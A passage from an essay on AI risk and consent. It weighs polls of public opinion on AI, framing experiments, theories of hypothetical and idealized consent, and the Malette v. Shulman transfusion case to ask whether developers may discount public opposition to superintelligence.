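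The best comparison of opinion before and after the hacking is in The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough to prevent*, which covers a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on September 20. In that poll, 39% thought AI was having a negative impact on society. This was the highest share since Reuters/Ipsos began asking in March, but only three points higher than in August. If the August sample was about the same size, the margin of error on that change is nearly four points. The August figure may also include some of the reaction to the hacking, which would make the full effect larger than three points.

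The share of Americans who say AI is moving too fast hasn't jumped either. Only some of the polls report a "not sure" group, so the fairest comparison leaves that group out. Of those who gave an opinion, 75% said "too fast" in Pew's February poll. The figure was 71% in early May, when YouGov (2026) reported no unsure respondents, and 74% three weeks later, when it did report some. Leaving them out removes the apparent six-point fall in May. In the late September AP-NORC poll that the Los Angeles Times reported, the figure was about 65%, though a different pollster may explain the lower figure. Most Americans already thought AI was moving too fast before the summer, so a defender of AI development can't dismiss that view as panic over the hacking.

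Other opinions have barely moved over longer periods. In March 2026, 21% of Americans thought they could trust information from AI most or almost all of the time, which the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) describes as largely unchanged since April 2025.

### Experiments with one-sided messages

Researchers can also test how settled opinions are by trying to change them. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) tried this with single sentences in March 2020. They divided 1,936 American adults from a probability-based panel into four groups. One group read that AI could make people safer and solve many of the world's problems (the "social progress" frame). Another read that AI brings many dangers and "could spell the end of humanity" (the "Pandora's box" frame). A third read both sentences, and a control group read neither. Everyone then answered three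 questions, about developing AI, funding research on it and banning it, and the researchers combined each person's answers into a score from 0 (most opposed) to 4 (most supportive).

The average score was 2.59 after the hopeful sentence, 2.50 with no message and 2.41 after the frightening one. Neither sentence had a statistically significant effect compared with no message. The scores after the two sentences did differ significantly from each other, but only by 0.17 standard deviations, which is small by the usual conventions. People who read both sentences averaged 2.55, close to the score with no message.

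Bingaman and colleagues also showed most participants pictures, which had no clear effect by themselves but strengthened a matching message. Support was highest (2.70) among people who saw images of the voice assistants Siri and Alexa with the hopeful sentence, and lowest (2.22) among those who saw killer robots from films with the frightening one.

Longer messages have larger effects. In May 2024 another team gave some respondents a mock news article of about 400 words on either the benefits or the risks of AI. Both articles covered the same topics, such as health care, jobs and education. A control group read only a short definition of AI. Compared with the control group, the favourable article raised support for developing AI by 0.24 points on a scale from 1 to 7, and the unfavourable one lowered it by 0.67. The two groups of readers differed by 0.91 points, about 15% of the scale's length.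 The single sentences in the earlier experiment moved people by less than 5% of its scale.

The comparison between the two article groups is more reliable than either group's comparison with the control group. The researchers excluded anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but the control group had no article to read, so more careless respondents probably remained in it. The analysis included 1,330 people in the control group but only 829 and 877 in the other two groups.

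These articles had less effect on opinions about regulation. The unfavourable one increased the importance people gave to federal regulation by 0.21 points. The favourable one made no significant difference, so readers can apparently become keener on AI without wanting fewer rules for it. But opinions about regulation can change, since a favourable account of AI's environmental effects reduced support for regulation in the experiment by Brodeur, Cook and Valenta.

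The Existential Risk Observatory tested how real news items about the danger of AI and the case for a pause affected people's opinions. It surveyed about 50 people per item, before and after they read or watched it. On average, support for a pause by the labs rose from 24% to 39%, and support for a government-imposed pause rose from 22% to 35%. The share answering "maybe" hardly changed, while the share saying no to a pause by the labs fell from 39% to 27%. Support was highest after the CNN and CNBC items, with 54% saying yes to a pause by the labs, but it fell among people who saw Fox News coverage.

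This is weaker evidence than the other two experiments provide. With 50 people per item, each percentage has a margin of error of up to 14 points. The report describes no control group, and people who answer the same question twice in one sitting may guess what the researchers hope to find. A commenter also pointed out that the volunteers came from Prolific, whose unadjusted samples lean heavily Democratic. The average change is large enough that the items probably persuaded some people, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

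All three studies measured opinions straight after the message, so none shows whether the effect lasted a week or would persist after people heard a reply from the other side.

### How much people care

People may also hold an opinion without thinking the issue is very important. *The Argument*, an American magazine, surveyed 3,008 registered voters between May 29 and June 3, 2026. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) reports that 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all respondents thought extinction was likely but didn't put AI in their top two.

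These figures imply that only about 2% of voters both expected extinction and ranked AI that highly. Roughly one in 13 of those who expected extinction ranked it that highly, compared with about one in 18 of everyone else. Since expecting extinction made so little difference to how people ranked AI, many of those who expected it can't have believed it the way they would believe their house was on fire.

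Still, it goes too far to say that voters don't care. Someone who expects the catastrophe in 80 years may reasonably put her rent first, and someone who thinks no politician can prevent it may not count it as a political issue. With only two choices, voters also have to leave out many things that matter to them. When AP-NORC asked about AI directly, most adults said that keeping it under human control was very important.

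Unprompted answers also suggest that AI is rarely the first danger people think of. In the summer of 2024, Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults to list the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next hundred years. About 9% mentioned AI, compared with 58% for climate change and 42% for nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction. When YouGov offered a list of possible causes the year before, about 17% chose AI. Rethink Priorities suggests that some people find the danger plausible only when someone mentions it, or worry about looking silly if they bring it up themselves.

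Jain's figure predates the summer's news, and AI may have become more important to voters since then. In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% of Americans said they had followed the news about AI companies calling for a slowdown. There are signs of a change in Britain too. LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings* reports a September Opinium survey in which almost one in four adults said they had cut down on AI or stopped using it because of the warnings. Most of them had only cut down, and people don't always describe their own habits accurately. But cutting back on a useful tool is harder than answering a survey question, so if these people did what they said, they hold their opinions with some conviction.

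## Does stated opposition defeat the claim that people would consent?

Suppose most Americans do want AI to slow down and will want the same next year. A defender of AI development can still claim that they would consent to the risk if they knew more or thought harder. Their opposition could count against this claim in two ways.

Stated opposition could be evidence that the claim is false. If you wanted to borrow a neighbour's ladder while she was out, you might think she wouldn't mind. Remembering that she has complained about people who borrow her tools should make you less sure, though she may have been thinking of someone else.

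Opposition could also be a defeater, a fact that removes the justification a claim of consent would otherwise give. If your neighbour is at home and refuses to lend you her ladder, you may not take it, even if you are right that she would have agreed in a better mood. Her refusal differs from a complaint you remember her making, which stronger evidence that she would agree can outweigh.

### How much the evidence weighs

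The more surprising opposition would be if a claim were true, the more it should lower our confidence in that claim. The example below uses invented probabilities to apply this to the informed-opinion claim, that people would consent if they knew the facts.

Assume the claim has a 50% chance of being true before we consider the polls. If it is true, we assume a 60% chance that polls would still find as much opposition as they do now, because many people haven't heard about the benefits. If it is false, we assume a 90% chance. Out of 1,000 possible worlds, informed people would consent in 500, and polls would find this much opposition in 300 of those. Informed people would refuse in the other 500, and polls would find this much opposition in 450 of those. Our world is one of the 750 where polls find this much opposition, and informed people would consent in 300 of them, so the polls lower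 the probability of the claim from 50% to 40%.

In general, if *p* is the probability of the claim before the polls, *a* is the chance of such opposition if the claim is true, and *b* is the chance if it is false, the new probability is

*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*).

If *a* is 20% instead of 60%, the claim falls to 18%. The table adds two other starting points, with *b* still at 90%.

| Probability before the polls | After, if *a* is 60% | After, if *a* is 20% |
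|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14% | 5% |
| 50% | 40% | 18% |
| 80% | 73% | 47% |

Two people can accept the same polls and still disagree about whether informed people would consent. Someone who starts out 80% confident that they would, and who thinks ignorance explains most of the opposition, ends up 73% confident after considering the polls. Her arithmetic is right, but she has to defend both the initial 80% and the assumption about ignorance.

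Repeating the calculation for every new poll would be a mistake. Treating ten polls as separate evidence, each with *a* at 60%, would lower the claim's probability from 50% to below 2%. But if people oppose AI because they haven't heard about the benefits, that will affect all ten polls. Once the first few agree, another poll with a similar question adds little evidence.

A majority saying AI is moving "too fast" is quite likely whether or not informed people would consent, because people who would eventually accept the risks might well think AI is moving too fast today. If that majority had an 85% chance when the claim is true and a 95% chance when it is false, finding it would lower the claim's probability only from 50% to 47%. A new poll could provide stronger evidence by telling people about the benefits and then asking whether they would accept a stated risk. A majority who refused would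 be much more surprising if the claim were true, and would lower its probability much further.

### What hypothetical consent can justify

A refusal can defeat hypothetical consent only if hypothetical consent had some force to begin with. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought it had none of its own. He was criticising John Rawls, who argued that principles of justice are those that people would choose under fair conditions. Stark (2000), in *Hypothetical Consent and Justification*, quotes Dworkin's complaint that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all", rather than a weaker sort of contract. Dworkin also argued that the fact that I would have agreed to a rule adds nothing to my reasons for agreeing, whereas a real agreement would. This is the argument about underlying reasons that Enoch resists.

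Stark accepts part of this. If she agrees to pay someone $25 to weed her garden, he has a right to the money once he has done the work. If he weeds it without asking, he has no such right, even if he is correct that she would have agreed. In her view, only actual consent can license force.

Yet Stark thinks hypothetical consent can still show that a principle is justified, meaning that people have good reason to follow it. This doesn't settle whether anyone may make them follow it. She gives the example of Canada's government, which may be perfectly legitimate even though an American at home has no duty to obey it. According to Stark, Rawls didn't claim that people must obey his principles because they would have chosen them. He argued separately that everyone has a natural duty to support just institutions that apply to them.

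A defender of AI development could use Stark's reply to argue that people have good reason to accept the gamble, but she would need something more to justify taking it for them. Although developers who build a dangerous system aren't enforcing a law, they are exposing people to a risk of death whether those people like it or not, which seems to need permission at least as much as collecting $25 does. Stark likewise says that a patient who has surgery against her will hasn't had it voluntarily, however good her reasons for having it. So even if Bostrom's comparison with risky surgery shows that accepting the risk of AI development is wise, it doesn't show that developers may impose that risk without people's permission.

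Governments are a special case because nobody can choose to be born outside every political system and few people can easily leave one. The philosopher Thomas Nagel, whom Stark quotes, argued that showing everyone has sufficient reason to accept such a system is as close as we can come to making it voluntary. Superintelligence doesn't exist yet, so we can still ask people about it, and that makes a substitute for asking much harder to justify.

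Enoch is more sympathetic to hypothetical consent than Dworkin, but he too thinks it can't replace people's sovereignty, their right to decide. He gives the example of his daughter, who sometimes won't pass him the salt at family dinners because she worries about his health. He appreciates her concern and has no deep commitment to salty food, but if he insists, the decision is his, even if he would have decided otherwise under other conditions.

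Enoch doesn't think all refusals have the same weight, though. He imagines two conscious patients who refuse a blood transfusion, one because she is a Christian Scientist and the other because he is afraid of needles. She regards her faith as part of who she is, whereas he may wish he were rid of his fear. Enoch thinks it is at least worse to override her refusal than his. If the patient who fears needles then loses consciousness, Enoch thinks the doctors may give him the transfusion, even though they know he would still refuse it if he were awake.

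Some opposition to AI may be like the fear of needles. One woman might dread AI because of a film about killer robots and wish that she didn't. Another might oppose it because she is devoted to her children and thinks it could kill them. Both would give a pollster the same answer, so a poll can't show whose refusal expresses a deep commitment.

But Enoch thinks sovereignty is especially important in politics. It seems to him "entirely ludicrous" to force a policy on opponents and then tell them that their liberty is intact because their own deeper commitments favour it. He grants that it would count in an arrangement's favour if it fit everyone's deep commitments, but a dictator who governed in perfect accord with them would still be a dictator if the people had no say. Enoch concludes that theories that base political authority on hypothetical consent are hopeless. If so, the defender's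 claim has a problem even before anyone refuses, and a refusal makes the problem worse.

### A known refusal in an emergency

The law of emergency treatment relies on something very like hypothetical consent, and judges have had to decide what happens when a patient has refused treatment. A leading case is the Ontario Court of Appeal's *Malette v. Shulman* (1990). In 1979 an ambulance brought Georgette Malette to a hospital, unconscious and bleeding heavily after a car crash. Dr David Shulman gave her fluids, the standard treatment before blood.

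A nurse then found a signed card in her purse on which she had asked, in French, that nobody give her blood under any circumstances, because she was a Jehovah's Witness. The card listed alternatives she would accept, including the fluid that Shulman had already ordered. It was undated and unwitnessed. Her condition got worse, and Shulman, who knew about the card, gave her blood. About three hours later her daughter arrived and told him to stop, but he refused. Malette recovered well and sued him.

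The trial judge found that Shulman had acted competently and may well have saved Malette's life, but still awarded her $20,000 for battery, the legal wrong of touching someone harmfully or offensively without consent. The Ontario Court of Appeal upheld the award. It reasoned that a doctor may treat an unconscious patient in an emergency because he can assume that the patient, as a reasonable person, would want the help. If Malette had not carried the card, Shulman would not have been liable for giving her blood. Once he knew of her refusal, he could no longer make that assumption, even if he and most other people thought her decision foolish.

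Shulman's doubts about the card resemble those a defender of AI might raise about polls. Malette might have changed her beliefs, or signed because her family pressed her to. She might not have understood the risk when she signed, or might have changed her mind if Shulman had been able to warn her. His lawyer argued that only an informed refusal counts, so a doctor who can't advise a patient may ignore her instructions.

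The trial judge rejected this and said that the right to refuse treatment doesn't depend on understanding the risks. The Ontario Court of Appeal didn't decide whether the law ever requires a refusal to be informed, but it held that Shulman's lack of a chance to advise the patient couldn't cancel instructions written for exactly that situation. He could have ignored the card if he had had good reason to think it didn't express her wishes, but he had only speculation.

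This case is a strong example of a refusal defeating the claim that someone would consent. Shulman was liable because Malette had refused and he had no good reason to doubt that the refusal was hers, even if he was right about what she would have said after a frank talk about her chances.

The emergency rule is also narrower than a defender of AI might hope. The judgment quotes a legal textbook that limits the rule to cases where the patient can't decide and nobody with legal authority can decide for her, where waiting for consent would put her at risk of serious injury or death, and where a reasonable person would consent, as this patient probably would. Members of the public, unlike an unconscious patient, can decide for themselves. Even if delay would cause deaths, as a defender might argue, asking need not add much delay, because developers could ask people's permission to launch superintelligence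 while they are still working on it.

The first test of an atomic bomb, in July 1945, was closer to the case of a patient with no card. As Häggström recounts, physicists had considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. They thought it very unlikely, though their report ended by recommending further work. The project was secret, so the public had no chance to object, and a defender of the physicists could at least say that they knew of no refusal. AI companies don't have this defense, because they work in public and can read the polls.

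### What opposition does to each version of the claim

Opposition can show that the present-opinion claim is false. If most people refused the risk when asked about it directly, there would be no hypothetical consent, so the question of whether refusal overrides it would not arise. Existing polls ask about pace, rules and pauses instead, so they can at most make the claim less likely.

The informed-opinion claim can be true even if people refuse, but their refusal takes away much of its moral force. In Enoch's example, a composer seems to have made a mistake in a score. Someone who quietly corrects it might be respecting her authority over her music, since she presumably meant to write the right note. If she is in the room and insists that the note is correct, he can argue with her, and he may even change it out of loyalty to her deeper musical aims, but he can't claim to be respecting her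 authority. Likewise, a developer who thinks the public is misinformed can try to inform it and ask again. If he goes ahead against its stated wishes, he can't justify this by saying the decision was really the public's.

The bystander holds back the man on the unstable bridge, despite his objection, only because an interpreter would take too long to arrive. Once somebody can explain the danger, the man can choose for himself. The example seems to show that an actual objection needn't defeat hypothetical consent when there is no time to explain the danger. An AI company, however, can explain its case to the public, and launching superintelligence might not leave people a later chance to object.

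Opposition is weaker evidence against the ideal-agent claim, which is about whether people would consent if they were fully informed and fully rational. If present opposition were equally likely whether or not they would consent under those conditions, it wouldn't change the claim's probability.

Basing the claim on what people would accept if they were ideally rational protects it from polls but also makes it less useful. Enoch compares two patients who refuse a blood transfusion, one because he fears needles and the other because she is a Christian Scientist. He supposes that if they were rational, the first would lose his fear, the second would lose her faith, and both would accept the transfusion. Enoch still thinks it is worse to give it to the Christian Scientist, because her faith is central to her life whether or not it is rational. So we can't determine how we may treat a person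 just from what they would accept if they were ideally rational.

Polls bear only indirectly on the ought-to-consent claim, which says that people would be wrong to refuse. Enoch points out that someone who asks what Jesus would do may treat the answer as evidence of what is right without thinking that Jesus's choice makes it right. Similarly, if people refused a risk after careful thought, their refusal would be some evidence that refusing is reasonable. Quick answers to an online survey are very weak evidence of this.

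A refusal might also count even if it is wrong. The Ontario Court of Appeal said that patients must be free to make choices that others find unwise or foolish. A defender of the claim could appeal to "normative consent", but Estlund presents that idea as a theory of authority in *Reply to Copp, Gaus, Richardson, and Edmundson*. The defender would need a separate argument to get from a government's right to give orders to a company's right to put people's lives at risk.

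The defender's better answer is that Malette was deciding only about her own body, whereas someone who stops superintelligence also withholds its medicine from a dying man who wants to take the gamble. The Ontario Court of Appeal accepted that the state may sometimes compel medical procedures to remove a health threat to the community, and it noted that protecting innocent third parties wasn't an issue in Malette's case. It clearly is an issue with AI. But going ahead affects third parties just as much, because the dying man can't take the gamble without exposing everyone else to it. So neither one person's refusal nor another's willingness can settle the matter the way Malette's refusal settled hers.

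### Slower, not yet, and only a poll

Defenders can also deny that the polls contain any refusals. They can argue, for example, that people who want slower development haven't refused the gamble. This argument is limited but correct. A patient who asks her surgeon to wait until spring may still intend to have the operation.

She hasn't agreed to have it this week, however. Malette's card allowed some fluids but excluded blood, and her acceptance of the fluids gave nobody permission to give her blood. If "this risk" means building superintelligence at some point, a wish to go slowly does little to weaken the claim of consent. If "this risk" means building it as fast as companies now can, the wish counts directly against the claim, because speed affects how much safety work gets done first.

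A defender can also fairly reply that people who say nobody should build advanced AI until developers can show that it is safe are agreeing conditionally. Stark distinguishes conditional agreement from hypothetical consent. Someone who promises to drive a friend to the airport if her car is still being repaired has actually consented, although that situation may never arise.

Conditional consent applies only if the condition is met. Someone who agrees to AI "once it is safe" does consent to a safe system, but not to one with a 20% chance of killing her. She might accept that risk if she believed nobody could ever make the system safer, but her answer doesn't show that she would. Her condition is even some evidence of caution, since people willing to take large risks have less reason to insist on it. In practice, it matters who decides whether developers have met the condition. If the companies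 decide for themselves, her agreement comes close to giving them the permission they wanted.

The third reply is that answering a poll isn't an act of refusal. Malette signed her card and carried it to instruct any doctor who might treat her. Someone who clicks "strongly oppose" in an anonymous online survey may be doing it for a small reward, and isn't instructing anyone. Most people have never answered such a survey.

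This reply is largely correct, but if an answer to a pollster is too casual to count as a refusal, it is also too casual to count as consent, so the defender couldn't rely on a favourable poll either. She also can't treat everyone else's silence as agreement. Some people have also refused more deliberately, for example by signing the Statement on Superintelligence, which is much closer to carrying a card, though the signatories may not resemble the public as a whole.

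Poll answers can matter even if they aren't refusals. Under the emergency rule, as the Ontario Court of Appeal states it, a doctor may proceed only if he has no reason to believe that the patient would decline. Evidence less explicit than a signed card might give him such a reason. Polls give AI companies reason to believe that many people would decline at least some of what the companies are doing. This doesn't prove that anyone has refused the risks, but it makes it harder to presume, without further argument, that people would accept them.

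### Everyone, most people and the public as a whole

The claim that everyone would consent is false if even one person would refuse. If 99.9% of the world's eight billion people would accept the risk, eight million still would not. No serious poll finds anything close to that level of agreement about AI, so this claim fails even if every poll has exaggerated the opposition.

Most defenders would be wiser to claim only that most people would consent. That claim can be true even if many people object, but it does less to justify the risk. Suppose a doctor has ten unconscious patients who need blood, and she knows from their families that exactly three would refuse it, but the records are lost and she can't tell which three. She might defend each transfusion on the ground that the patient would probably consent, but she also knows that if she treats all ten, she will treat three people against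 their will. A developer who releases a dangerous system is in a similar position, except that he can't expose only willing people to the risk, even if he knows who they are.

In medicine, each patient usually decides for herself, but letting each person decide about AI would give everyone a veto, which Häggström rejects. Geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, also cannot be limited to those who agree to it. Häggström considers it perhaps the closest comparison in the literature because, like AI, it could affect virtually everyone.

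He asks instead for collective consent, which means that the group decides through a procedure that its members have reason to accept. Suppose 100 people own flats in a building and vote 60 to 40 to replace the roof. An owner who voted against it still has to pay her share. She didn't consent to the roof, but she accepted the voting rules when she bought the flat. Her opposition doesn't defeat the decision, because nobody claimed that the decision needed her personal agreement.

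Such a vote can't authorise everything. The same 60 owners couldn't vote to force a blood transfusion on her. The risk from AI resembles the roof because one decision has to apply to everybody, but it also resembles the transfusion because each person's life is at stake. Democracies do sometimes put unwilling people's lives at risk, as when they go to war. We generally expect them to make these decisions through a parliament or an election, with open debate and a chance to remove the people responsible. A company's forecast of how the public would vote involves no such process and gives the public no chance to debate the decision or remove those who made it.

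Even if a poll found majority support, that wouldn't establish consent. Suppose a well-designed survey showed that 70% of adults worldwide would accept a 5% chance of catastrophe for the benefits of superintelligence. That would be excellent evidence for the present-opinion claim, understood as a claim about most people, and would suggest that a referendum might pass. But even an accurate poll on the eve of an election doesn't make the leading candidate president, because voters can still change their minds and haven't yet given anyone the office.

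Some of the 70% might even object to a launch. Enoch mentions an example from the philosopher Japa Pallikkathayil, about a colleague who would gladly lend you a book if you asked but would resent your taking it without asking. Similarly, a person might be willing to take the risk of AI and still be angry that a company took it for her without asking. It would still be true that she would say yes if asked, but being asked is part of what makes the risk acceptable to her.

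Majority opposition to the same gamble would have a more direct effect. It would show that today's public would probably not give collective consent, and since no vote has taken place, there is no actual consent to cite instead. A defender might call this asymmetry unfair, because opponents need only a majority in a poll to undermine the claim while supporters need an election, and in the meantime people die of diseases that superintelligence might have cured.

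The asymmetry arises because the defender needs permission to do something to other people, while the other side only has to show that she doesn't have it. In Malette's case, too, doing nothing might have led to a death, and the doctor still had no right to act. But Malette was refusing treatment for herself, whereas a majority that stops AI also refuses on behalf of patients who would have taken the chance. Bostrom's figures suggest that some of those patients would give up far more than the healthy people who outvoted them, and equal votes don't reflect that difference.

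The people who vote also have to be the people who bear the risk. An American election could settle what American companies may do under American law, but it couldn't provide the consent of people in other countries, who would face the same catastrophe without a vote.

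## May opposition be discounted as uninformed or irrational?

A defender of AI development can argue that people want long and happy lives for themselves and their families, and that they oppose AI in polls because they are wrong about how it would affect those lives. This resembles an example that crazy88 and a co-author give on the discussion forum LessWrong, in which a man reaches for a glass of bleach because he thinks it is water. They use it to show how ignorance can separate what people ask for from what they care about.

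The argument for discounting uninformed opposition is strong. If a woman supports a pause only because she doesn't know it would delay a treatment she needs, a government that acts on her answer gives her something she doesn't want.

Bostrom describes one mistake that could lead people to undervalue the benefits. Some people think of life as a cup that is full at about 70, so that later years add little. He suspects they are confusing old age with the illness, loneliness and pain that usually come with it. Someone who says she wouldn't want to live to 200 may be picturing a century in a nursing home, whereas superintelligence, if it went well, might keep her as healthy as a 20-year-old. In one study, hospital patients over 80 refused to trade much of a remaining year for better health, and the survivors were willing to trade even less when researchers asked them again a year later. This suggests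 that life looks more worth having at 80 than younger people expect, though the study concerned only a single year and so reveals little about how people would value centuries.

### Mistakes and other reasons

In a footnote to his paper, Bostrom lists reasons why people's stated preferences about the timing of superintelligence may not match their narrow self-interest. He doesn't claim that anyone may overrule those preferences. Some of these reasons are mistakes people make, which idealization might correct, and others are not. The table sorts the reasons. All its examples are invented except the grandparent.

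| Reason for the difference | Example | May a defender correct for it? |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about the risks or benefits | A man thinks AI is useless in medical research | Yes, where the facts are known |
| Beliefs about matters Bostrom sets aside, such as theology | A woman thinks God forbids radical life extension | Only by settling the theology |
| Misunderstood interests | A man imagines that a longer life must be a frail one | Yes, if he would recognise the mistake |
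| Social pressure | A woman hides her enthusiasm for AI from an interviewer | Yes, by letting her answer in private |
| Care for particular people | A grandmother wants a delay for her grandchild's sake | No |
| Concern for future generations | A man wants humanity to outlive him | No |
| Glory, profit or influence | An engineer wants to build superintelligence first | No, though it is a reason to distrust his judgement of other people |

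Even false beliefs can be hard to correct. A respondent who puts the chance of catastrophe at 30% may be wrong, but experts disagree about the figure, so a defender who "corrects" her to 3% is replacing her guess with his own. He can more easily correct her if she thinks that AI companies have already agreed to stop, because he can show her that they haven't.

The grandmother's preference departs from her self-interest because she loves someone, which isn't a mistake. Treating it as one replaces the question of what she wants with the question of what would be good for her alone. Bostrom suggests that concern for relatives may roughly cancel out across the population. He may be right, but a poll of all adults already includes both the grandmother and her grown-up grandchildren. If their concerns cancel out, the totals will already reflect that, and nobody needs to adjust the answers.

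### What a fully informed self would want

Philosophers have long tried to work out what people would want if they made no mistakes, mostly as part of a theory of well-being. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart but doesn't know that they are incompatible. On a full-information account, what is good for her depends on what she would want if she knew what each of her options would be like. Richard Brandt and Peter Railton, among others, have defended such accounts.

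crazy88 and the co-author explain a complication. A woman who wants to see a film would do well to look up when it starts, but a fully informed version of her would already know and have no wish to look. Railton therefore asks what the informed version would want the ordinary person to want. This turns the informed self into an adviser. In the case of AI, she would know the true chance of catastrophe and what life with superintelligence was like, and would tell her ordinary self whether to accept the risk.

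But what is good for a person isn't always what she would choose. Sobel notes that defenders of these accounts have usually excluded some informed desires from a person's good, which leaves room for self-sacrifice. A firefighter who goes back into a burning house may know all the facts and still choose something worse for herself. Likewise, a mother could learn everything an adviser knows, including that the gamble on AI would be good for her, and still refuse it for the sake of other people. Her refusal would be fully informed, so a theory of her well-being is no reason to discount it.

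Critics also doubt that the idea of a fully informed adviser is coherent. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, calls the approach "unworkable", and crazy88 and the co-author summarize four of his objections. One is that a person's outlook changes with age, so she has many informed selves, who may disagree. In Bostrom's model, a woman with 60 years left to live should refuse a risk that she should accept when she has five years left, and it isn't obvious which of her informed selves speaks for her.

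Two other objections concern experience. Sobel argues that people can judge some lives only by living them, and that living one may spoil their judgement of another. The adviser might therefore have to live each life in turn, forget it before starting the next, and recover all her memories at the end. Sobel thinks she might then be too changed to judge any of the lives fairly, or might go mad.

His last objection is especially awkward for a defender of AI. An adviser who had experienced perfection might think her ordinary self better off dead, as we might think of ourselves after a severe brain injury. Someone who had enjoyed 1,400 years of perfect health might see little to lose in an ordinary life of 40 years, and so recommend the gamble at almost any risk. But her advice would come from the contrast between the two lives, even though the ordinary one might still be well worth keeping.

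Norlin (1995), reviewing an article by the philosopher Connie Rosati, describes a different worry, that a person's informed self may be too unlike them to advise them. An adviser needs empathy to understand how a tactless remark hurts people, but a person without empathy may not care what such an adviser recommends, just as someone who hates chocolate needn't order a chocolate pie because an imaginary chocolate-lover would want it. Rosati also argues that some choices shape the person who makes them. An adviser who could fully appreciate both a life of sympathy and a life of indifference would have to be so changeable that she had no character of her own on which to base a preference. The choice about AI may be of this kind, since a person who had lived for centuries among superintelligent machines might have quite different attachments from anyone alive now.

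Norlin replies that Rosati hasn't shown such an adviser to be impossible. He adds that her objections apply only if the adviser knows everything. If "full information" means everything this particular person can know, she can remain recognisably herself. crazy88 and the co-author point out that a definition of what is good for someone has to work in every case, while a method for finding it need only be reasonably accurate. They imagine simulating many versions of a person and letting them vote to settle disputes between her younger and older selves, though nobody can do this yet.

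These replies make it reasonable to ask what this woman would say in a calm moment, after learning what she is able to learn. That question is close to the informed-opinion claim, and a researcher could try to answer it by informing her. The replies support the ideal-agent claim less well, because the more knowledge and rationality a defender adds to the imagined woman, the less reason the actual woman has to regard the answer as her own.

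### What licenses the correction?

Even if the idea of an informed self makes sense, someone has to explain why her answer should replace the actual person's. Enoch raised this problem in an earlier article, "Why Idealize?", and Sobel sets out Enoch's argument before replying to it. You might change the battery in your watch to make it more reliable, because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the time were whatever your watch showed, you couldn't make the watch more accurate. Similarly, it makes sense to correct people's desires if those desires are a guide to what is good for them, but it is harder to see why anyone should correct them if they settle what is good.

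A defender who appeals to consent has the same difficulty. In his later article on hypothetical consent, Enoch uses Jeremy Waldron's distinction between theories that appeal to people's will and theories that appeal to their reasons. If people's reasons make the risk of AI acceptable, the defender doesn't need their consent, but if their will makes it acceptable, he has to explain why he consults the will of people who don't exist.

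Sobel answers that idealization gives people an accurate idea of the options. To find out which flavour of ice cream someone likes best, researchers might cleanse her palate between tastes, vary the order and make sure she is equally hungry each time. They don't need an opinion about which flavour she ought to like, and they can run the test without knowing which one she is tasting. Enoch disagreed in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

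Sobel's answer is a sensible guide to reading polls, whatever its merits as a theory of well-being. It justifies telling respondents what a pause or a launch would involve, but not changing what they care about. If researchers kept cleansing a woman's palate until she stopped choosing peach, they would no longer be learning what she likes.

Enoch suspects that philosophers idealize desires so that their theory will give answers they already accept. Sobel finds this implausible, because nobody trying to rig the result would choose a method whose results are so hard to know. That is a fair defence of philosophers, but the same difficulty helps someone with money at stake, because nobody can check his claims about what a fully informed public would want.

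### Four requirements for a fair discount

The ice-cream test suggests how to discount opposition fairly. A defender of AI development should:

1. name the mistake, without treating opposition as proof of it;
2. show that it is common among opponents;
3. show that correcting it moves their answers towards acceptance;
4. apply the same correction to supporters and developers.

People might mistakenly think that a pause would switch off the chatbots they already use. A pollster could find out how many people believe this, and the terms of a proposed pause would show whether they were wrong. Calling people irrational about AI doesn't identify a mistake that could be checked in this way.

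To justify discounting opposition, a mistake also has to be common enough to matter, and people's answers have to depend on it. Many people hold false beliefs that don't affect their conclusions. Someone might be wrong about who owns OpenAI, for example, and still oppose superintelligence for reasons unrelated to the company.

Suppose that a share *O* of the public opposes a launch and a share *S* supports it. Among opponents, a fraction *e*₁ make some mistake, and a fraction *c*₁ of those would change sides if someone corrected it. Let *e*₂ and *c*₂ be the same fractions for supporters. After the correction, the share opposed is

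*O*(1 − *e*₁*c*₁) + *S* × *e*₂*c*₂.

For example, suppose 60% of the public is opposed and 40% is in favour. If half the opponents are mistaken and 40% of those would change sides if corrected, opposition falls by 12 points to 48%. But if 30% of supporters are also mistaken and 30% of those would change sides, opposition rises by 3.6 points to 51.6%. A defender who corrected only the opponents would wrongly conclude that most people were not opposed.

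The polls on pace and pauses provide almost none of these fractions, so a defender can't use them to show that ignorance explains much of the opposition, though he can reasonably suspect that it does.

A briefing meant to correct both sides should tell each what it may have overlooked. Bostrom lists many ways a pause could backfire. It might come too early and make people unwilling to pause later, or drive development into secret military programmes. Computer hardware might keep improving during the pause, so that AI advanced dangerously fast afterwards. Someone who supports a pause without having considered any of these risks is missing relevant information. But Bostrom also says that even a failed call for a pause might bring more money for safety research. A fair briefing would include that too, and would tell enthusiasts why some experts fear a catastrophe.

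Developers need the same scrutiny, although they know more than most people about how AI works. Bostrom mentions glory, profit and influence as reasons why some people might want to speed up superintelligence, and notes that those who take part in a successful launch might gain far more than everyone else. Wanting these things isn't a mistake, but a developer's willingness to gamble for them is poor evidence that people without the same prospects would take the gamble.

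His interest also makes him a bad judge of whether the public is being irrational. We wouldn't let a surgeon who earns a fee for each operation decide that a patient's refusal was too confused to count. If he dismisses the public's fear because it is an emotion, he should be equally suspicious of his own excitement.

### Two opponents of AI

Two women, Anna and Beth, might both tell a pollster that nobody should launch superintelligence. Anna has seen a lot of films about killer robots. Beth has read about the subject, thinks there is a 5% chance of everyone dying, and won't accept that risk to her children.

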